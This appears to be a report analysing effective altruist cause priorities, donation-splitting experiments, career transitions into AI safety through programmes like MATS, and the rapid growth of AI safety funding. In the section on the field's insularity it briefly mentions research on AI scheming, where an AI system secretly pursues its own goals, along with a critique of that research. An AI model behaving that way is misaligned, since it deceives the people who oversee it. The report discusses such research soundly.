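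Average support for a cause can rise between survey waves without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents favour AI safety in one wave. If 100 people who favour global health then drop out and 100 newcomers who favour AI safety replace them, the share rises from 30% to 40%. When climate change overtook AI risk in the number of top-priority ratings in 2019, Rethink Charity couldn't tell whether long-standing members had changed their views, the movement had recruited different people, or the survey had reached a different part of the movement.

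The 2024 respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources, on average giving 37% to near-term work for people, 35% to longtermist causes (those chosen for their effect on the far future, including AI risk) and 24% to near-term work for animals. These figures, with another 10% for other causes, add up to more than 100% because the researchers averaged each category separately. Only a few respondents gave any one area the whole budget, so the even average does not come from three camps that each want everything for their own cause. But someone who wants the movement to fund several causes may still give their own money to only one.

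The case for exclusive giving relies on risk neutrality. In 2022, 37% of survey respondents agreed with being roughly risk-neutral even if it made them more likely to have no impact at all, and 41% disagreed. Many effective altruists apparently share some of Evie's reluctance to spend $1,000 on something that will almost certainly change nothing. According to Ballan, people who accepted risk neutrality tended to give AI risk a higher priority.

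A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. The 2024 ratings can't show how the movement responded to the sharp timeline updates of autumn 2026.

### Where the money went

The best data on donations by cause are much older. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covers donations from 2019. Of 2,056 respondents, 1,423 said how much they had given, and only 429 named recipients that the researchers could sort by cause.

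| Cause | Share of the 429 who gave to it | Total reported |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 62% | $1,703,870 |
| Animals | 27.3% | $645,086 |
| The long-term future and AI | 18.2% | $418,403 |
| The effective altruism movement itself | 17.2% | $330,910 |

The long-term future and AI received about 13.5% of this money, although about 41% of people in the movement had recently chosen the long-term future as their top broad area. Some of those people presumably worked on the problem instead of donating. Others may have thought, like the parent who kept giving to global health, that large funders had already paid for the most obvious AI safety work. Many may also have held the opinion without acting on it, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

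The percentages add up to about 125%, so some donors must have given to more than one of the four causes. If each of those donors gave to exactly two, they made up at least a quarter of the 429. Giving to only one cause was probably common in this group, but far from universal.

The sums of money are less reliable. The recipients in the table account for $3.1 million of the $10.7 million that respondents said they had donated, and 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the $10.7 million. One or two rich donors could have changed the ranking by declining to name their charities. Earlier estimates also suggest that only about 40% of very engaged effective altruists and about 20% of Giving What We Can's members complete the survey.

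Rethink Priorities matched 441 people across the 2019 and 2020 surveys and compared what they had planned to give with what they later reported giving. The two amounts were closely correlated (0.95), and on average people reported giving more than they had planned. Among all respondents, however, the typical gift was about $450 less than the typical plan. The matched group may look more reliable because people who had followed through on their plans were more willing to take another survey.

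The researchers could have used a sample like this to test whether people change where they donate when their AI timelines change. They would have needed to ask the same people, two years running, when they expected powerful AI and which causes they had funded. Instead, they compared the amounts people donated. After 2020, the survey stopped asking which charities people supported, so that more people would finish it. No published result from these surveys comes from asking whether a change in AI timeline had led someone to move donations or change jobs. The last figures on donations by cause are for 2019, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the survey doesn't show where people gave in the period when such moves were most likely.

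### The American public

Americans in general rank causes very differently. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for Pulse, its regular poll on attitudes to giving, and adjusted the results to represent the adult population. A randomly chosen half of the sample rated the importance of ten causes, and the other half rated how much they supported or opposed donations to them.

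Cancer research came first on both questions, scoring 8.9 out of 10 for importance and 2.4 for donations on a scale from −3 to +3, where negative scores meant opposition. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last on donations at 1.1, which is still mild support.

Nuclear weapons scored 8.3 for importance, among the highest of the ten. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any donation that would reduce the danger. This might also explain part of AI risk's low score, although the researchers suggested it only for nuclear weapons.

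These ratings don't show which causes people would give up to support others. Someone can rate all ten causes at 9 out of 10, but a donor with $500 has to leave most of them out. The ratings also depend on wording. Each cause came with a short description, and the one for mental health mentioned access to care in the United States, which may have reminded respondents of people they knew.

Opinion hardly changed between this poll and the first one, which Rethink Priorities conducted with 4,890 adults from July to September 2024. In the first poll, AI risk also divided people less than causes such as climate change did. By April 2025 the public had seen more than two years of argument about AI and extinction, but not the incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. An advocate seeking donations from the general public would start from broad but weak approval.

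### Splitting when one charity does more good

In most of the surveys above, respondents could disagree about which cause does the most good. Psychologists remove that disagreement by telling people which option does the most good. In 2011, Baron and Szymanska published four studies, with about 273 participants in total, in which people gave some of an imaginary budget to the charity they knew was worse. In *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), Chan and Feldman repeated all four studies with 1,403 American online workers, about 350 in each.

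In one question, participants divided money between charity A, which can save a life for $10,000, and charity B, which needs $12,500. Both help the same groups of people with the same problems. The question involves no moral uncertainty, no doubt about the estimates and no sign of diminishing returns, so the reasons for splitting donations given earlier in this report mostly don't apply. Participants still gave B an average of 18.6% of the money. In two other versions, they gave the worse charity 15% and 13%.

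The average participant's division of $100,000 would save about 9.6 lives, slightly fewer than the ten saved by giving everything to A. The difference becomes large only when the charities' costs per life saved are far apart. If B needed $1 million to save a life, the same division would save 8.2.

The averages probably exaggerate how many people wanted to split. The lowest share anyone could give B was zero, so careless answers pushed the average up. If one participant in ten had ticked boxes at random, that alone would have added about 5 percentage points to B's share.

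Baron and Szymanska had concluded that people knew splitting was inefficient and did it anyway. In their fourth study, participants' idea of the right division favoured the worse charity more than their idea of the most efficient division did. Chan and Feldman asked the same questions, with answers running from 1 (everything to the better charity) to 5 (everything to the worse one):

| Version | Right division | Division that would feel best | Most efficient division |
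|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.44 |

In the first version, the three answers were nearly identical. In the other two, about four-fifths of the shortfall from giving everything to the better charity remained when people described the most efficient division. Most of the splitting in this larger sample therefore looks like inattention or a mistake about efficiency, and only a little like a deliberate sacrifice. However, participants answered the questions in a fixed order, and some may have repeated their first answer.

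The middle column fits poorly with Null's finding that satisfaction explained two-thirds of the splitting she observed. If people split to feel good, the division that felt best should have differed more from the efficient one. But these participants earned $1.80 for a survey and gave away hypothetical money, so they could get little satisfaction from giving.

In another question, one charity put everything into a single project with a 75% chance of helping many children. The other ran several projects, each with a 70% chance of helping some children. Participants gave the second charity 31% of the money. Chan and Feldman count this as inefficient diversification, but someone who is cautious in Buchak's sense could knowingly choose the second charity. With five independent projects, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.25%, compared with 25% for the single project. When the two charities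 were equally efficient and risk-free, participants divided the money almost evenly between the charity with more projects and the one with fewer.

People also confused average value with marginal value, a mistake that could easily affect a choice between an established charity and a new AI safety group. In one question, two charities would each prevent five deaths with the next $10,000, but one had cost much more to set up. That money was already spent, so it shouldn't have affected the choice. Participants still gave 59.5% to the charity that had been cheaper to start. On a similar question in another of the studies, participants gave 70% to the charity with the better past record.

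### What other people think of a splitter

Some people may split their donations because it looks better to others. In one experiment in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, participants rated a person whom several organisations had asked for money. Donors who divided a gift equally among all the organisations averaged 1.85, while those who gave to only one averaged 1.39. Giving nearly six times as much (420,000 Swedish kronor instead of 72,000) had about the same effect, raising the average rating from 1.38 to 1.86. A second experiment found a clearer preference for the donor who split the gift, by 3.28 to 2.24.

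People therefore seem to judge donors slightly more harshly for giving to only one charity, at least when the rejected charities have all asked for help. The participants didn't hear the donor's reasons, whereas Dickens published pages of his. His readers argued about whether he had picked the right group, not whether he was unkind to the other 27.

### How the list of options changes the answer

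In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, global poverty received the most top-priority ratings when AI, pandemics and nuclear war were separate options. Largely the same people, answering on the same day, most often chose the long-term future when it was a single option covering all of those dangers and they could pick only one cause.

The same could happen to a donor who divides money evenly among the listed causes, because her split depends on how whoever writes the list groups them. If the list is "global poverty, animals and existential risk", she gives existential risk a third, but if it is "global poverty, animals, AI, pandemics and nuclear war", she gives the same group of dangers three-fifths, though she has learned nothing new about any of them.

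*The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations* (Ein-Gar and Give’on, 2022) reports two experiments that varied the maximum number of causes donors could mark as important to them. A lower maximum made people more likely to donate afterwards and increased the amount they gave.

Comparing causes side by side may also improve donors' decisions. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* (Habib, Hardisty and colleagues, 2024) reports six preregistered experiments on fundraising appeals and an analysis of more than 10,000 projects on a crowdfunding site. When people saw several causes together, they gave more to the one farther from its target. When they saw each cause alone, this preference disappeared or reversed in favor of the one closer to its target. A donor who compares AI safety groups is more likely to notice which of them is short of money. But a large gap may only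 mean that a group set an ambitious target, so it is a poor substitute for asking what the next dollar would pay for.

### Offering people a split

Splitting a donation looks like an error in Baron and Szymanska's studies because the alternative was giving everything to the better charity. Most donors never consider doing that. Their realistic alternative is giving everything to a personal favourite, and compared with that, a split can greatly increase the good they do.

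Caviola and Greene (2023) tested this in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*. They first asked participants for the name and website of their favourite charity. They then gave participants a short description of Deworm the World, a programme that treats children for parasitic worms, and presented it as one of the most effective charities in the world.

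When participants had to choose between two charities, only 18% chose deworming, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023). When they could also split the money equally, most did, and deworming received 76% more in total.

The increase came from people who split their donations. Suppose 100 people have $100 each and 18 of them give it all to deworming, which receives $1,800. A 76% increase brings that to about $3,170. If at least half of the people split, they supply at least $2,500 of it. That leaves at most about $670, so no more than seven people gave everything to deworming. The offer therefore cut the number of people giving only to deworming from 18 to seven or fewer, but still raised far more money for it because many more people stopped giving everything to their favourite charity.

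This suggests that someone raising money for AI safety could do better by proposing a split to a friend who has never given to it, and not mentioning splits to a friend who already gives all their donations to it. This is only an analogy, because deworming is a cheap health programme that helps children within years, while AI safety groups ask donors to accept a long argument about a danger that hasn't happened. Fewer people might agree to give half their donations to AI safety than to deworming.

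In a second experiment, participants found a split more appealing when the researchers described the other charity as effective than when they called it popular or described it neutrally. Participants wanted to do some good efficiently, not just support two charities, as long as they could keep supporting the cause they loved.

Caviola and Greene then added matching money, at a higher rate for people who gave a larger share of their gift to the effective charity. This raised effective giving by a further 55%. According to the Harvard Gazette, about a third of donors were willing to pay for the matching themselves.

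The researchers also tried the method outside the laboratory, on a website called Giving Multiplier. Caviola and Greene's *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* reports that the site raised $1.5 million from about 3,500 donations in that time. Most of the money went to highly effective charities, and most came from donors who were new to effective altruism. The donors gave real money, about $430 per donation on average. But everyone who used the site saw the offer to split their donation, so the totals can't show what they would have given without the offer. The average gift was also much smaller than Kaufman's $143,000 in a year, and a donor who regrets a gift of that size has not lost their retirement savings or their profession.

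## What happens to people who try to move into AI safety

People give up far more to change careers than to split a donation, and the personal accounts can't show how often a career change succeeds. The organisations that train, advise and hire newcomers have records on thousands of people, but these mostly cover those who got in. They are therefore much better evidence of how many places exist than of what happened to everyone else.

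### From a first course to a job

The usual route starts with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety and biosecurity, offers a free 90-minute introduction, followed by online courses of 25 to 40 hours. Newcomers then do a project they can show to employers, such as repeating a published experiment or writing a policy memo. BlueDot gives grants of up to $20,000 for projects. Before looking for a job, many people also apply for a fellowship, which pays them to work under an experienced mentor for a few months. MATS (2026), the programme that later hired Chapman, offered its autumn fellows ten weeks with housing, meals and $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

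People can skip steps, as Irpan did when he moved to a safety team at the company where he already worked, and as Chapman did when he became an operations director without doing a fellowship. The route suits researchers better than people with other skills. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), a freelancer doubts that every specialist from outside research and policy needs to complete so many steps to show knowledge and commitment, and worries that few will finish.

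### Getting into a fellowship

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
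| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 1,683 applicants interested in experimental research, 6.4% got an offer. Of the 445 interested in policy and strategy, only 3.8% did. (Applicants could tick several subjects.)

Competition has increased, though recently by less than the twentyfold rise in three years that Transformer reported. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications four cohorts earlier, and the number has not quite doubled since. Most of the twentyfold growth must have come before that, unless Transformer counted applications differently.

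A rejection from MATS is weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work, especially if they narrowly missed a place. MATS (2026) compared the applications of people in three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings. Mentors rated only people MATS had admitted, so applications may still be good at identifying those who would have struggled badly.

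About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach mentor review and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. These figures don't really support MATS's claim that most of the gap comes from the early stages. People who fell far short the first time presumably gave up, so the gap doesn't show that the average rejected applicant would do better by trying again.

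### What happens after a fellowship

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If the same share of people with summer offers end up in the field, that will be about 95 people, or 4% of applicants. Some of the other applicants will enter the field by another route.

People counted as having successfully moved into AI safety range from permanent employees to independent researchers whose grants end in six months. MATS followed up with the scholars in its spring 2024 extension, an extra phase for people who had finished the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and 17% still hadn't found employment that December. A third of the scholars were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD, while only 6% worked at technical safety organisations.

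In a 2024 review, MATS listed three early alumni who had described themselves as working on AI capabilities, which many people in AI safety consider harmful. Two of them worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of work Coxon's friend had urged him to leave.

The most detailed survey of MATS alumni is also the least reliable. In 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so. MATS writes that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but its table gives 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations, so either the categories overlap or there is a mistake.

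The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better skills, with 32 mentions, while 30 alumni mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a good reference help a fellow get a job ahead of other candidates, which helps the field only if the fellow is a better hire than the person who would otherwise have got the job.

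### How many jobs there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent workers in 2025. The same author had put the total at 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. A commenter thought the new estimate was probably much too low because it left out dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add some of them.

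In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full-time on making AI go well. This was a rough total, whereas the earlier estimate came from adding up the staff of known organisations, so the difference doesn't mean that the field doubled in a year.

Even with 3,000 jobs, one programme can noticeably affect competition for them. MATS now runs three cohorts a year of about 120 fellows each. If 75% of them stay in the field, MATS will add 270 people a year, and a field of 2,500 would have to grow by 11% a year just to employ them.

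The size of the field also makes one of BlueDot's claims hard to interpret. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that held for all alumni, it would be at least 2,500 people, about as many as work in the whole field. The 25% may describe only recent graduates, or BlueDot may count roles in biosecurity, in government or at AI companies that Erwan would leave out. A prospective student would need to know which roles count before treating 25% as the chance of getting a safety job.

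### What 80,000 Hours counts

80,000 Hours says it has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers towards AI risk. It describes this help as "support, resources, and research", which could range from useful articles to an introduction that led to a job. Its records for individual services are more specific.

Most of the placements 80,000 Hours knows about come through its job board. Staff surveyed 91 organisations in late 2025 and learned of about 181 placements they hadn't known about, though some of these people may have been hired years earlier (80,000 Hours, *Half-year update*, 2026). Placements can include fellowships, contract work, scholarships and volunteering. Not all are in AI safety, because in 2025 the board still listed jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare.

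Only 45 of the 91 organisations gave usable answers about candidate quality. At those 45, about 20.8% of the top candidates came through the job board. The organisations received more low-quality applications through the board than in 2024, though their median satisfaction with it stayed at 8 out of 10.

80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board during 2024. Its records probably miss many placements, and it thought the true number could be up to three times as high. Even at that higher number, users clicked on vacancies about 2,300 times for every placement. This ratio reflects how much people look at vacancies rather than how often applicants succeed, because most clicks don't lead to an application.

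Other counts turn out too high. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into jobs that do more good, reported more than 50 career transitions in 2025 across several causes. It also removed a few previously counted transitions that had never happened. Other organisations could easily have the same problem, since people often report a career change when they accept an offer or make a plan.

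### Why a placement is not a counterfactual placement

Suppose a job board records 100 placements in AI safety in one year, and each person hired does 1 unit of useful work that year. Without the board, 50 of them would have found the same vacancy another way. For another 40 posts, the employer would have hired a runner-up who does 90% as much work. The last 10 posts would have stayed empty.

| Without the job board | Placements | Gain from each | Total gain |
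|---|---|---|---|
| The same person gets the job | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A runner-up gets it | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| The post stays empty | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The board has recorded 100 placements but added 14 units of work. The real gain will be a little lower, because the ten people who filled otherwise empty posts would have done something else that year. It could be much lower if they would otherwise have run vaccination programmes. It could also be higher if the runners-up took other posts that would have stayed empty.

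The strictest count comes from the headhunting service at 80,000 Hours, which sends employers lists of candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20. It described 15 cases in 2025 as hires for roles that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. Its evidence was that the employer hadn't been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. That rules out the first row of the table but not the second, because the employer might still have hired somebody else. Only the employer can say what it would have done, and 80,000 Hours admits this is difficult to establish.

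MATS could estimate its effect fairly easily. It offered 126 people places for the summer and put another 63 on a waiting list. If it followed both groups for two years and found that 75% of the fellows and 50% of the people who never got off the waiting list were working in AI safety, the programme's effect would be closer to 25 percentage points than 75. Even 25 would probably be an overestimate, because the fellows ranked higher to begin with.

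Funders have spent millions on individual career changes, with little public evidence about the results. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* records $6.7 million in grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* now offer $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to work full-time on a career move. Recipients also have regular check-ins to review the evidence and adapt the plan, which should at least help them notice early if the move isn't working.

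Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has estimated that each dollar it gave to a recent group of career programmes would create about $5,500 of social benefit. It calls the estimates early and uncertain, and not all of the programmes are about AI. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their outcomes. A return that large probably depends much more on how valuable the funder thinks each additional worker is than on how many people the programmes have placed.

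### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

MATS calls reducing AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Many applicants find this baffling. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asks how the work can be neglected when every new post seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, and found evidence for both complaints. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked immediately qualified, yet some posts stayed empty for months.

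Part of the explanation is that an employer with 20 qualified candidates and one job has to reject 19 people who could do it. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* points out that even someone among the top five candidates is more likely to be rejected than to get an offer. Someone with a one-in-five chance at each of ten jobs would still have an 11% chance of being rejected by all ten, if the decisions were independent.

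Posts stay empty partly because some candidates are weaker than their CVs suggest. One employer found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. AI tools now make it easy to produce a CV that matches any job description, so employers have more applications to read and less reason to believe them.

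A small organisation may also be unable to use most of the good people who apply. Suppose a junior researcher would produce 0.5 units of work a year but take up a fifth of the time of a manager who would otherwise produce 3 units. Hiring the junior researcher adds 0.5 units and loses 0.6, so the organisation is better off leaving the post empty. A senior researcher who produces 1 unit and needs no supervision would be worth hiring. So the organisation can truthfully say it is desperate for people while rejecting hundreds of promising applicants.

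Employers may also be too cautious. Seven interviewees on the applicants' side called hiring in the field conservative, citing drawn-out hiring rounds and employers that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. But an empty post also does harm, especially for anyone who thinks the decisive events could come within two years, since six months without a head of operations would be a quarter of that time. Some employers may also fail to recognise good candidates. Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were supposed to be about a candidate's values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended.

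Most of the applicants interviewed came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Their accounts can't show how many good people the field turns away. But the accounts of people who hire make it hard to believe that applicants' lack of ability is the only problem.

More applicants can help employers even if most of them are not hired. An applicant who is no different from the 670 others for a post has a one in 671 chance of being the best. Someone with a rare combination of skills, such as experience in both chip design and government, may have a very good chance. When 80,000 Hours or MATS says the field needs people, readers may want to ask which people, and whether any employer has recently tried to hire someone like them.

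### What a failed attempt costs

Failure does little harm if it means only a few wasted evenings. At Chapman's average of four hours each, the 670 applications for one post would take about 2,700 hours in total, roughly a year and a half of full-time work, but only half a day per applicant. The time lost rises quickly for people who reach the later stages. One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team.

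Lost pay is usually a much larger cost. Suppose four people who each earn $120,000 each take a $60,000 grant to spend a year retraining, and one of them gets a job in AI safety. The funder has paid $240,000 and the four have given up another $240,000 in income, so the one successful move has cost $480,000. If there was an even chance that the successful person would have got in anyway, the cost per additional worker is $960,000. Charities might lose money too. If all four give away 10% of their income, they would give $24,000 less that year.

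At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. A student who drops out, as Blair did, takes a different risk, because a job that ends after a year may leave them with neither a degree nor much experience. Before leaving, a student can ask whether the university would hold their place. Taking formal leave for a ten-week fellowship is much safer than withdrawing.

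Distress is harder to measure than income. Thirteen of the interviewees, who had an average of 15 years' experience, called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Seven people complained about the lack of useful feedback. Candidates often couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time, so they didn't know whether to train, rewrite their CV or stop. One interviewee kept criticism of an employer private because the organisation also gave references. A long run of unexplained rejections must be particularly hard for people who already believe humanity may have only a few years left.

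What people learn while trying to move into AI safety may not help them much elsewhere. A software engineer who spends six months training and testing language models gains a skill that many companies want. Spending that time learning the field's vocabulary, attending its conferences and meeting its staff improves a person's chances in AI safety but is of little use to a bank or a hospital. Experienced people can also struggle to bring their existing skills into the field. One interviewee with about 15 years in digital products found that safety organisations couldn't think of any way to use those skills.

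A person can limit these losses by deciding in advance what would justify resigning. They might apply for ten suitable jobs while still employed, and resign only if at least two employers offer a final interview. They may still be rejected, but they will have a salary while they apply.

### Is the field too insular?

Newcomers who do get in join a small community whose members often fund, hire, live with and date one another. Critics think this is unfair to outsiders and also makes the field's research worse. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in which "being too insular" was among the most commonly named mistakes of the field. The article argues that the community long preferred private meetings with officials and executives to public outreach, and left others to shape the public debate.

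Critics say too many newcomers to safety research take up the same few ideas. Their usual example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained to Transformer that trainees ignore the academic literature and reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, said it appeals to academics partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

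A closed community may also be slow to notice its mistakes. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The critics think a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI could do the same. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

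People in the field defend its habits mainly by citing the need for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish online before peer review, but they don't excuse ignoring earlier research, since a newcomer can search the literature in a few days.

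Alex Altair, an independent researcher, defended hiring people he already knew, because checking a stranger takes much more work. That is reasonable for a team of four, but it is a poor policy for an organisation that keeps saying it can't find anyone, because it hasn't tried the people it doesn't know. MATS has some evidence on this from its own admissions. References from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with being selected than any other kind of reference, but they added little to predictions of how mentors would later rate a fellow after MATS accounted for other information.

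The field has begun to broaden. MATS now accepts people for policy, security, biosecurity and founding organisations as well as research, and says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook. Concentrating on a few ideas can be reasonable, because the most promising approach should attract the most people. But the hundredth person to join a popular project will usually add less than the tenth, and popular subjects can lose support. Google DeepMind, for example, has already pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. A newcomer who picks the subject with the most mentors may get a fellowship more easily, but could then be competing for jobs with everyone else who made the same choice.

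## What an extra donation does in a field with large funders

A $10,000 gift may achieve much less than the charity's results suggest if a large funder would have paid for the work anyway. This problem is growing in AI safety because the field's main funders were expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by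 Geoffrey Irving.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* has estimates for the other large funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
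| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new fund | $0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

These rough guesses add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the one it reports itself, and the 2026 figure for Longview is double its figure for the first six months. But Coefficient Giving's own numbers show nearly the same rate of growth. SFF, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds, was about 6% of the 2025 total and is under 2% of the 2026 total. Government money is still small by comparison. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put total support for its Alignment Project at £27 million when it announced the first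 60 grants.

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, as in the logarithmic example earlier, tripling the field's budget cuts that value to about a third. In the running example, saving a life through AI safety cost $1,250. If that was right for 2025, the cost would now be about $4,100, which is within GiveWell's range for malaria and vitamin charities.

But the supply of good projects has also grown, so the real fall is probably smaller. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for SFF. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

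### More money than people to spend it

Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on what it can do. It has 70 staff working on AI safety, according to the bulletin, or about $14 million in expected 2026 grants per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two such staff, or $125 million per person. Large funders have responded by moving faster. Coefficient Giving, for example, approved $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation about it.

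*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over the next several years, but that most of this money depends on very few advisers who can vet projects. The post is a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage. Another post by Coefficient Giving staff, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, attributes most of the gaps in the field to a lack of promising applications.

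Coefficient Giving has since put money behind that diagnosis. It launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who would start new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what they can apply for:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation and expand it over 18 to 36 months
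- $20 million to $200 million or more for exceptional teams

The smallest of these grants is worth twenty gifts of $10,000. A small donor who hears about a promising new group should therefore ask whether it has applied for one. A rejection or no reply wouldn't prove the group is weak, because Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down good proposals and doesn't expect to answer every submission.

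### From a pledge to a spent dollar

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price, or an average of $16 billion each, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. But the listing documents describe the pledges as revocable and not legally binding, according to *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* ("Anthropic's founders set aside 80% of their shares!"), an article in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. A charity that hired people expecting this money would have no claim on a founder who changed their mind.

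Very little of what Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged was cash in November. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* ("Anthropic's co-founders plan to sell some of their shares at the listing"). If all seven gave away everything they raised, the total would be less than 2% of their pledges.

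Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express reports that the fund will be a company owned by Anthropic. A nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish tax returns, but the fund won't have to. Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

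Anthropic matches gifts of equity from its 5,300 employees with further shares, but many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. At least 50 current and former staff have pledged a tenth of their income, according to Takvim. Any estimate of what the rest will give is mostly guesswork.

Money passes through several stages before it pays for any work, and a headline may refer to any of them. The OpenAI Foundation has published enough to compare some of these stages:

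| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owned, as OpenAI shares and rights to shares, at the end of 2025 | $167 billion |
| Promised to AI resilience and health, with no deadline | $25 billion |
| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion |
| Paid out of that $1 billion | Several hundred million dollars |

The first figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the second from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and the last two from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has $167 billion in assets, making it the largest US charity by assets"). The grants approved so far are about 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

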